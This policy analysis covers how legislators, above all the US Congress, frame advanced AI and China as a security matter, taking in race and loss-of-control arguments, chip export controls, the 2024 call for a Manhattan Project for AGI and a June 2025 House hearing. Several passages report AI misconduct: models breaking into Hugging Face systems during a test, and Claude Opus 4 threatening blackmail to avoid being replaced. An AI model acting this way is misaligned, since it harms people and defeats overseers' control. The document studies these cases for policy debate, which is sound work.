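# National-Security Arguments about Advanced AI and China in Legislatures

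## How advanced AI becomes a security question in a legislature

Since 2023, national legislatures, above all the United States Congress, have increasingly debated advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. The debate covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and the more advanced systems that may follow from them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence would be far more capable than any human at nearly all of it. Some legislators want their own country to build such systems before China does, and some want to keep China from getting the means to build them. Others fear that AI may escape human control no matter who builds it, and a few conclude that rival states should agree on limits.

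Giving an issue a national-security framing means presenting it as a threat to the state. This changes who makes decisions about it, how fast they decide, and which measures seem acceptable.

### Frames and threats

Entman's *Framing* (1993), still a standard reference in communication research, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a thing and making them more noticeable to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news about foreign affairs. Reporters and officials picked out civil wars as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes, because a listener who knows a civil war only in these terms has little reason to ask whether the two sides might negotiate.

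Scholars of international relations have a stronger concept for threats, which the Copenhagen School, whose core members are Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, calls securitization. A speaker declares that something threatens the existence of a thing the community values, an audience accepts the claim, and exceptional measures become possible. Stritzel (2007) quotes their definition of securitization as a "successful speech act", meaning that the words themselves help make something a security matter. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, illustrates this with the migrant camp at Calais. Calling the camp "the Jungle" portrays it as lawless and dangerous, and people who accept that picture will more readily accept harsh measures against it.

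Democracies seldom suspend the law to meet a threat, but their responses can still be exceptional. In *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, Floyd (2016) counts new laws, new emergency powers, and the use of existing security machinery on a problem it has not handled before as exceptional in a liberal democracy. A recent AI case fits the third. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The department relied on export law dating from 2018, and Congress passed no new law. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. International users got the more widely used one back only on 1 July.

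Securitization theory explains how an issue reaches the security agenda better than it explains what officials do with it afterwards. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) makes this point and maps which words occur together in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "safety" appears with "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the word is *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and the word most closely associated with it is "stability". Officials who all speak of AI safety may therefore mean different things.

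### Four arguments and what each assumes

Four arguments recur, and each can be laid out in Entman's terms.

| Argument | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | A rival builds AGI or superintelligence first | The rival's ambition, and delay at home | Defeat by an authoritarian state would be intolerable | Public money, faster building, fewer rules |
| Denial | The rival gets advanced AI with outside help | Sales, smuggling and copying | Equipping a rival for profit is wrong | Controls on chips, models and know-how |
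| Loss of control | AI systems stop obeying people | Developers cannot reliably set or check a system's goals | Building what nobody can control is reckless | Testing, shutdown powers, limits on development |
| Agreement | All states share the danger and none dares stop alone | Mistrust between rivals | Racing endangers everyone, the racer included | Verified limits on both sides |

**The race argument** has a strong and a mild version. The strong version lay behind a congressional commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), it depends on the premises that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. For the advantage to be decisive, the leap in capability must be sudden, since rivals could otherwise keep pace or interfere,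 and it must defeat nuclear deterrence, since the loser could otherwise still threaten to retaliate.

The mild version of the argument, which is only that the United States must keep its general lead, is much more common in Congress. Those who make it usually conclude that safety rules should be light. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds three premises in it: that a lead won by speed lasts, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that speed adds more to security than safeguards do. Abiri rejects all three, and against the first cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. That is strong evidence about ordinary progress, but it is weaker against someone who expects recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors, because a lead of a few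 months might then be enough to pull away for good.

**The denial argument** assumes that a rival cannot make enough of the inputs that advanced AI depends on, and that export controls can keep the technology from reaching it. The first assumption had good support in 2026, when *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, had 5.3 per cent of the production capacity of Nvidia, the dominant American designer, in 2025, and expected the figure to fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. The second is more doubtful, because, as the same paper notes, users in a restricted country can rent the chips in a data centre elsewhere. Models are even harder to control than chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a developer can acquire some of a stronger model's abilities by training a new model on its outputs, a method called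 distillation. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because the knowledge spread through publications and free software.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives the usual steps of **the loss-of-control argument**. Training rewards a system for what it does, but developers remain largely ignorant of why it does those things, so its goals may differ from the ones they intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and isn't switched off. A system much smarter than its overseers could hide its aims and resist correction. None of these steps requires the system to be malicious or conscious. If they all hold, the builder's nationality offers no protection.

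People disagree about how much existing incidents prove. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in an environment OpenAI had believed was sealed. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. Woodward and Rogoyski say the models did what OpenAI had told them to do, and blame the people who reduced the safeguards and did not isolate the test. Entman's scheme fits this disagreement well, because a legislator who blames the models will want limits on what companies build, while one who blames the company will want rules on how it tests.

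**The agreement argument** starts from the shared danger and adds that each state would rather see both sides stop than both race, and that each could check that the other had stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to examine when a pause would serve a state's own interest. In their model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both sides. In a simplified case, two equal states compete for a prize that goes wholly to the winner, and a state racing alone is sure to finish first. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If a joint pause leaves each side an even chance of a safe victory later, the pause is worth 0.5, and a state does better to keep the pause than to cheat once *C* exceeds about 2.3.

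The full model also has less reassuring outcomes. If the two sides are close and have little fear of catastrophe, both race. At intermediate values, a joint pause is stable only if each trusts the other to keep it. Sometimes the leader would pause but the laggard would not, because it sees a chance to overtake. The result therefore depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, which the model takes as given. Critics of a pause argue more simply that China would carry on. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

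The race and loss-of-control arguments conflict most sharply because they share a premise. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, if that state lost control. The sudden leap that would make the advantage decisive would also make control hardest. An advocate of racing can reply that a country well ahead could use part of its lead to work on safety, but that requires the lead to last, which Abiri doubts. Denial and agreement also conflict, since export controls may deepen the mistrust that stands in the way of a treaty, but both policies depend on knowing where the chips are.

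One speaker can hold several of these positions at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that AI posed grave threats to American security within two to three years. Abiri reports that he also said an American pause would hand power to adversaries. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes him from the same year on AI as a possible threat to all of humanity. These views are consistent for someone who thinks that the danger is real and that a careful developer should meet it first. A legislator could quote him either to warn of the danger or to argue against a pause.

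### Why chips are the part a state can control

Export controls and treaties need something that a state can find, count and withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why AI chips qualify. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power, so others can detect it. Chips are physical, so a seller can refuse to hand them over. Officials can measure computing power. A few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the machines that print the circuits, whereas data, algorithms and trained models have no comparable bottleneck.

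Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds a reason to act early. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run the finished model, and the best open-weight models each take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Control over training also weakens with time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three to sixty each year. Even at the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips would need about 1,200 four years later.

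US controls on exports of advanced chips to China, in place since October 2022, also have an enforcement gap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the rules depend on checking who uses a chip after the sale and spotting diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. According to *5G CATS* (2026), US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business in October 2026 on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million worth of servers had gone to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork.

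Inspections can fail too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment alleging that the accused showed inspectors dummy servers with real-looking serial-number stickers after shipping the working ones to China. One remedy the paper assesses is a timing check, in which a trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal can travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The check cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald, who favour export controls, add that the same tools could one day monitor an international agreement.

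### How Congress handles such a question

In both houses of Congress, a bill's subject determines which committee considers it first. Export controls go to the Foreign Affairs Committee in the House and the Banking Committee in the Senate. Defence goes to the two Armed Services Committees, and domestic rules for AI companies go mostly to the two commerce committees. A sponsor who writes an AI bill as a defence measure can therefore change which members consider it. The House also has a select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which can investigate and hold hearings but cannot send a bill to the floor.

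A committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, chooses the topics of its hearings and invites most of the witnesses, while the minority usually invites one. Testimony is therefore not a representative sample of expert opinion. When Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called a hearing on AI in May 2025, he titled it "Winning the AI Race". Industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). Members of the minority who cannot get a hearing sometimes hold a shadow hearing, which has no formal powers.

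Hearings do not change the law. A committee must first amend a bill and vote to send it on, then both houses must pass the same text, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Most bills never leave committee. Congress also takes advice from commissions it created, such as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports every year and whose recommendations are not binding.

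Sponsors of a stalled bill try to attach it to one that has to pass, usually the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, passed as part of an NDAA. An attached measure can still fail, because negotiators from the two houses settle the final text largely in private and can drop a clause that one house has approved.

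The NDAA authorizes programmes but does not fund them. Separate appropriations acts, written by other committees, provide the money, and a programme can exist in law for years without any. For example, the Trump administration requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027 for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would not be enough for the bureau to carry out its duties.

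### Three tests of influence

Security language appears throughout these debates, but it may not be the reason for the laws that follow. Entman warned that a frame can appear in a text without influencing its audience. Floyd counts an issue as securitized only if someone identifies a threat, the relevant official changes course, and the official justifies the change by that threat. But officials can give security reasons for what they wanted to do anyway. Three further tests help distinguish these cases.

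It matters whether the security argument appears in a bill's text, and where. Sponsors can easily put China into a title or a list of findings. The argument counts for more if the threat determines a definition, a power or a penalty, so that the bill would work differently without it.

The best evidence that a security argument changed votes is a member who opposed an earlier version of a measure, then supported the same policy once its sponsors recast it as a security measure. Such evidence is scarce because committees often approve bills by voice vote, with no record of names, and nobody can infer a member's view of one clause from a vote on a whole National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

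Lobbying, a scandal or an approaching election may explain a legislative result as well as a security argument does. Abiri argues that the case against AI rules survives because it suits technology companies and politicians, whatever its merits. Companies also use security arguments when they lobby, so the effects of lobbying and security concerns can be hard to separate. In March 2025, for example, Google asked the White House for federal preemption, a national law that displaces state laws on the same subject, and gave national security as one of its reasons. In such cases, the order of events may be the best evidence available, especially whether members changed their position before or after the company began lobbying them.

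## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project to build general AI

The race argument reached Congress in its strong form on 19 November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. The report's first recommendation was a crash programme to build AGI. The proposal took up a few lines of the almost 800-page report, and Congress never funded it.

### The commission and its standing

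Congress set up the commission in October 2000 through that year's defence authorization act to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress" on how trade and economic ties with China affect American security. Each party's leader in each house appoints three of the commission's twelve members.

The influence of the USCC's reports comes from bipartisan agreement and the work behind each one. For the *2024 Report to Congress*, members held six public hearings, heard 59 expert witnesses and received classified briefings. All twelve voted for the report, which makes 32 recommendations and marks ten as the most important. Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, criticized the AGI proposal but described the commission as well respected in Washington.

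The Chinese news site Guancha, in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), quotes Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. The commission's members had just made their first trip to China in seven years, and the vice chair, Mike Kuiken, complained that many of the meetings they wanted had not taken place.

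A unanimous vote on a report of this length is weak evidence of what each member thought about any one proposal. Members vote on the whole report, and a commissioner who cared mostly about Taiwan or medicine supplies had little reason to delay it over the AGI proposal.

### What the commissioners asked for

The commissioners asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project was the wartime effort in which the US government, working with private companies, built the first atomic bombs.

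One proposal would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts, and the funding for them, with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress normally funds agencies year by year. A company with a multi-year contract can build a data centre knowing that the government will still be a customer when it opens.

The other is an order to the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX" rating to items that AI development needs. DX is the higher of two grades in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, and suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. Hyperdimensional explains that the government would then get priority for Nvidia's chips, capacity in existing data centres and industrial transformers, although it could not seize private property. Ball thought such a programme could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

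The commissioners gave no figure and named no agency to lead the work. Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, her report for Reuters, that they offered no specific investment strategy. The army ran the original Manhattan Project in secret, and the government owned the main plants. The commission's version would apparently leave the work with private companies. Ball listed questions that this raised and the report left open, such as whether the government would merge the leading laboratories, whether their many foreign employees could take part, and whether the public could ever use the result.

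The commissioners' definition of AGI also sets two standards, one harder than the other. They wrote that AGI means systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equals people in every domain meets the first, although the commissioners did not specify whether it must equal an average person or an expert. To meet the second, it must beat the best mathematician at mathematics, the best lawyer at law, and so on for every task, which most writers would call superintelligence. Since the definition joins the two with "and", a system must meet the harder one to count as AGI.

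This would matter to anyone running the programme, because a contract must specify what counts as delivery. Under the harder condition, a system that outperformed every human scientist but failed at one ordinary task would not count as AGI, though it might still give its owner most of the power that worried the commissioners. The drafting also seems to have been hurried. Hyperdimensional and the trade publication MeriTalk both quote a version in which AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, which the official text later changed to "surpass".

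### The argument and the evidence for it

The commissioners never laid out their reasoning for the programme. The report does have a chapter on technology, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), and the argument can be rebuilt from it. It needs five premises:

1. Leadership in AI decides the balance of power.
2. AGI is close enough for a crash programme to reach.
3. China may get there first.
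4. American companies will not win without the state.
5. The winner can control the system and keep the lead.

**Leadership and power.** The commissioners wrote that a country that secures a lead in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. They cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and they listed military uses such as autonomous vehicles and faster decision-making. These claims concern AI as a whole rather than general AI in particular. Ball pointed out that large general-purpose models were unlikely to be the basis of many of these military uses.

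The chapter also gives an example of a first mover losing its advantage. In 2019 the United States restricted the Chinese company Huawei's access to Google's Android phone software. Western critics dismissed Huawei's replacement, but five years later it ran on more than 900 million devices.

The chapter does not forecast when AGI will arrive. Ball doubted in 2024 that building ever larger models would bring the gains needed for AGI, and he cited press reports that three leading companies were disappointed with their next models. AI has improved so quickly since then that his objection has lost most of its force. The commissioners assumed that AGI was near without arguing for it. If they had made that argument in 2024, they would look far-sighted today.

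The chapter has plenty of evidence on China's position, but it is mixed. China's government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. By one estimate, the state had put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, and officials wanted to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. But the commissioners found that the United States led in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. They cited an estimate that Chinese factories were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and judged that China was unlikely to catch up at scale with current technology. None of this is evidence of a Chinese AGI project. Later specialist work, including RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) and *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), describes Beijing's priority as putting AI to use in the economy.

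**The need for the state.** The chapter's figures suggest that the United States was already winning through private investment. American multinationals in high-tech industries spent $529 billion on research and development in 2021, while their Chinese counterparts spent $154 billion. OpenAI, Google and Meta were installing tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, numbers that most Chinese firms could not match.

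The need for electricity is a better argument for state help. Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a one-gigawatt data centre in about six months, for instance near the Three Gorges Dam, while the United States had none ready. Ball took this as a warning that China might win a government-led race. A supporter of the programme could answer that the gap shows where federal money would help most, but the commissioners did not make that argument.

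**Control and a lasting lead.** The commissioners said nothing about control of general AI or a lasting lead in it. Katzke and Futerman's objection that a builder could lose control applies in full, as does the question of what the winner would do with its lead.

### "Then what?"

The journalist Garrison Lovely published the best-known criticism, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, in his newsletter Obsolete on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending the race. Ball noticed the same thing and suspected that somebody had added the proposal late, to see how the public would react.

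Lovely mainly criticized a commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely found no evidence in the report for this statement, and Helberg did not answer his request for comment. Lovely asked why the commissioners, if they had solid evidence, had left it out. He did not claim that China was not racing.

Helberg had been in a position to ask for it as co-chair of the February 2024 hearing on which the technology chapter draws. An analyst from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) testified there on Chinese AI. CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* lists the testimony's subjects as investment trends, the institutions behind commercial AI, and Chinese regulation. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the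 Pentagon. The commission was proposing large contracts for the industry he advised, though this does not show that he was wrong.

Lovely also looked at China's 2017 plan, which Lin (2026) says in *Forged in a Knife Fight* comes up in practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI. The plan targets an AI industry worth one trillion yuan in 2030. Lovely judged this only slightly more ambitious than ordinary market forecasts, and far below what anyone would expect from a country that planned to have AGI by then. He also found technical mistakes in the chapter, including references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3". These mistakes do not undermine the chapter's figures on chips and spending, but they suggest that no specialist read the AI pages closely.

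He ended with a comparison to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four such missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison suits Helberg's statement, which made a claim about a rival's programme without published evidence, but it suits the chapter less well because the commissioners said plainly that the United States was ahead.

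Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Lovely by drawing on Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science and had just returned from meetings with Chinese investors, researchers and officials. Hsu reported no Chinese crash programme and little interest in one. The people he met expected to follow a few years behind the Americans and make their money by applying the technology cheaply. Gwern granted that the United States could easily win the race because nobody else was competing, and asked what it would do after winning.

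In Gwern's scenario, America has AGI a year or two before China. This proves that AGI is possible, and China begins to race in earnest. The United States can use its head start to sabotage Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Only sabotage or threats would keep the lead, and both could start a war. Gwern thought that leaders unwilling to do either had no reason to race. He saw the Manhattan Project as a warning on this point, since it began as an effort to get the bomb before Hitler and continued after its leaders should have known that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project.

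Someone who expects recursive self-improvement can reply that a year might be enough to make the lead permanent, but that reply raises the problem of control again.

The strongest case for the commission is that the evidence for Helberg's claim may be classified, in which case Lovely could not have seen it. Members heard classified briefings and can put what they learn in a classified annex, but nobody without clearance can check whether this evidence exists. A government that wanted a decisive weapon would hide the work, as the United States did in the 1940s. China has also concentrated its resources on such goals before, and the commissioners cited Project 596, the national effort that produced its first atomic bomb in 1964.

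The case does not depend on proof of a Chinese project, however. If AGI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, even a small chance that China gets it first is a serious danger. Power lines and data centres take years to build, so a government that waits for proof may start too late. This also partly answers Gwern, since a state might race only to stop another from winning, whatever it could do with victory.

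But the same reasoning also supports measures that would guard against the danger without announcing a race, such as more spying on Chinese laboratories, better security at American ones and faster approval of power stations. If Hsu's account was right, Beijing had no reason to start racing, and an American announcement would have given it one.

### What followed in law and money

Congress did not create such a programme. The closest provision in law is Section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to form an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study how AI might develop towards AGI, track what adversaries are doing, and draft a policy for adopting and controlling systems more advanced than today's. AGI therefore appears in the operative text of a defence law, but as something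 to plan for. The section does not give contracts to AI companies or a priority rating to their suppliers, and it does not depend on the commission's proposal.

In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to begin the Genesis Mission, which combines the department's supercomputers and scientific data to train AI for research. His order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The mission's stated purpose is to speed up scientific discovery, and acquiring AGI is not among its goals. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on the funding Congress gives the department.

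Members of Congress also used China to argue over ordinary research budgets. *US must innovate faster to counter China's tech rise, lawmakers told* (Magnier, 2026) describes a hearing of the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 30 June 2026, where witnesses urged more investment in AI, robotics and chips and warned that the United States could lose its technological edge if research was cut. Kathy Castor, a Democrat from Florida, said that China had overtaken the United States in total spending on research and development while the administration had cancelled or frozen more than 7,800 research grants, and that scientists were leaving the country. Two years earlier, the commission's technology chapter had cited 2021 figures of $806 billion for American spending and $668 billion for Chinese spending.

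Castor and the 2024 commissioners agreed about the threat but disagreed about how to respond. The commissioners would have sent money to a few leading companies for the single goal of building AGI, while Castor was defending grants spread over thousands of projects, most of which have nothing to do with AGI. There is some historical support for her position. *AI innovation*, an Atlantic Council brief (deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, 2026), traces America's lead in AI to decades of patient federal spending on basic research and to strong universities. But that history does not settle how best to protect the lead now that companies do most of the expensive work.

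Her use of the argument also shows its limits. The administration that made the cuts often speaks of beating China, and members of the minority party could only object. Neither the commission's unanimous vote in 2024 nor the witnesses' warnings in 2026 had changed spending much on their own.

### AGI disappears from the list

The commission stopped asking for an AGI programme after one year. None of the published key recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) mentions AGI. The AI proposals that year concerned Chinese models, chips and data, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary of the report published on 18 November 2026.

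| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (key ones) | 32 (10) | 28 (10) | 30 (10) |
| Large technology goal | AGI, with no date | "Quantum First" by 2030 | A national data initiative |
| AI models | Contracts and supply priority for developers of AGI | None among the published key recommendations | Independent security reviews and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses |
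| AI chips | More staff and data for export enforcement | Tracking of chips; renting computing power instead of selling chips | Exporters to certify that sales to China do not use up capacity America needs |

In 2025 the commissioners applied the race argument to quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. They wrote that being first "could yield irreversible strategic consequences", a claim as strong as anything in the AGI proposal. They were more careful about the rest, setting a date of 2030 and choosing three fields in which a quantum computer should outperform ordinary ones: code-breaking and encryption, drug discovery, and materials science. They also said openly that they were presuming a Chinese race and that China was probably hiding its most advanced work. In 2024 Helberg had presented a similar claim about AGI as fact.

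One of the ten key recommendations in 2025 is classified. It concerns competition with China in advanced technology, but readers without clearance cannot know whether it covers AGI.

The commissioners gave no public reason for dropping the proposal. The change in membership may be enough to explain it. Four of the twelve who approved the 2024 report had left by November 2025, including Helberg, who had joined the State Department, and Michael Wessel, who had co-chaired the February 2024 hearing with him. Criticism may also have contributed, as may the sums that private companies were by then committing to data centres. RAND puts OpenAI's Stargate project alone at $100 billion to $500 billion. That much private money made it harder to justify a federal programme to pay for the same thing.

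By 2026 the commission had a new account of how China might win. *Two Loops* (2026), by USCC staff, argued that Chinese companies release open models which factories, warehouses and robot makers can use cheaply, and that this use produces real-world data. On this view the United States could keep the better models and still fall behind. According to Guancha, a further report in August 2026 said that the leading American companies had almost used up the open internet as training material, while China was collecting industrial data that web crawlers cannot reach. Kuiken called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation.

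This is still a race argument, based on a rival and the fear of falling behind. But it no longer depends on a single finish line, so Gwern's question has less force against it, because a country that leads in industrial robots can use its lead without attacking anyone. It also has better evidence behind it, since China's manufacturing strength is easier to observe than its intentions about AGI. Its weak point is the assumption that factory data will matter more than stronger general models, which the commissioners bet heavily on in 2024 and which may learn the same tasks with far less data.

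## The June 2025 House hearing on China and AI beyond human control

On 25 June 2025, seven months after the commission's call for a race to AGI, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing whose title, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", presupposed the race argument. Several members, however, used their five minutes to ask about AI systems that blackmail people, design their own successors or stop obeying anyone, and some observers thought Congress had reached a turning point. The official transcript (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025) records 100 minutes of talk and lists sixteen members present, eight from each party.

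### Two opening statements

John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the committee, said that the United States was in "a new Cold War" with AI at its centre. He thought America still led in talent, research and infrastructure, but that China was catching up through theft, chip smuggling and subsidies. He asked for "airtight" export controls and promoted his Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to report their location and companies to tell the government when chips were diverted. Moolenaar combined the race and denial arguments, since he thought America would stay ahead partly by keeping its technology out of Chinese hands.

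Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, showed a video of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, then a clip he introduced as coming from *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines have enslaved humanity. He told members they had just watched the last humans fight "a rogue AI army" that had escaped human control. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that the clip was not from that film.

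Krishnamoorthi called the army an example of AGI and added to the usual definition that such AI can act without human intervention. He then said China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", which would seek to surveil and suppress Americans. This is a different fear, because an AGI that Beijing used for surveillance would obey Beijing, while the army in the clip obeys nobody. He gave no evidence for the push, and neither had Helberg in 2024. The first witness described China as a "fast follower" that improves on other countries' inventions.

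He concluded, however, that nobody should release an AGI, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe, and he announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act. His evidence for the danger was a press report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI, which was weaker than the evidence the witnesses offered.

### The witnesses and their interests

**Thomas Mahnken** runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence strategy think tank. He thought America could lose either by slowing down out of fear or by carelessly letting China keep taking its innovations and data. He supported export controls but expected them to weaken as Chinese industry improved. When Moolenaar asked for lessons from the Cold War, Mahnken said controls on nuclear technology had worked fairly well because the technology was well defined and few people had the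 know-how. AI chips come close to meeting those conditions, but open-weight models don't meet them at all.

Mahnken also raised a danger that fits none of the four arguments. He said Chinese officers treat war as a science with a correct answer, and might trust an AI that wrongly predicted they could take Taiwan. They could then start a war they couldn't win. This could happen even if the AI were obedient and not very capable. Mahnken had no product to sell, but he studies long rivalries for a living, which gives him some reason to see AI as another one.

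**Mark Beall**, who helped set up the Pentagon's AI centre and co-founded the security firm Gladstone AI, now heads government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that America was in two races with China. The first was the familiar contest for economic and military advantage, which he said America could win. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems.

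He had been blunter in writing, where he said the second race "cannot be won – only survived" and that a treaty might be necessary. He left out both points when he spoke. He asked Congress to consider a "narrow dialogue" with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close, and said limits on superintelligence might be open to discussion if both sides could verify them. He also wanted a classified government programme to test models for loss of control and for use as weapons.

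Beall's two races use the same laboratories, chips and engineers, and it is hard to see how a country could speed up in the first without speeding up in the second. He wanted deregulation and "acceleration" for commercial and military AI. He came closest to addressing this problem in a reply about state laws, when he said that America's speed relative to China's was what mattered, so the United States could take some care at home and keep its lead by slowing China down. Safety would then depend on how well the export controls work, and he had just told the committee that smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 advanced chips into China in 2024.

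Beall's employer campaigns for the kind of oversight he recommended. It backed the AI Kill Switch Act a year after the hearing, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

**Jack Clark**, a co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, said that winning the race was "necessary, but not sufficient", because America also had to get safety right. He expected "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, to arrive by late 2026 or early 2027.

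Clark's main example was a test of Claude Opus 4, his company's best model at the time. Researchers had it act as an assistant at a fictional firm and gave it emails implying that it would soon be shut down and replaced, and showing that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair if the executive went ahead. Clark said that models from every major laboratory did similar things in such tests, and that nobody had yet seen the behaviour outside them.

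He concluded that America could manage this risk at home but not in China. His argument rests on American companies publishing results like those of the blackmail test, which lets outsiders respond. The test itself does not support his conclusion, since the models that resorted to blackmail were American.

Clark had more direct evidence about the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of DeepSeek's R1 models, which Anthropic judged to be about six months behind the American frontier when they were released. The updated R1 refused four of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused thirteen and twelve. The difference is large, but the Claude models still answered about half.

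Clark also had the most to gain of the three. In his written testimony, he said that all 18 American intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's models. He asked the government to approve whole families of models at once, buy directly from AI laboratories, and add AI to every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video. Stricter chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. These interests don't make his evidence wrong, and he had volunteered an embarrassing result about his own product. Nobody asked about Anthropic's government contracts. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark about conflicts of interest, but she meant his colleagues' past links to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Clark replied that Anthropic's goal was to win the race and make reliable technology.

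### Sorting the members' questions

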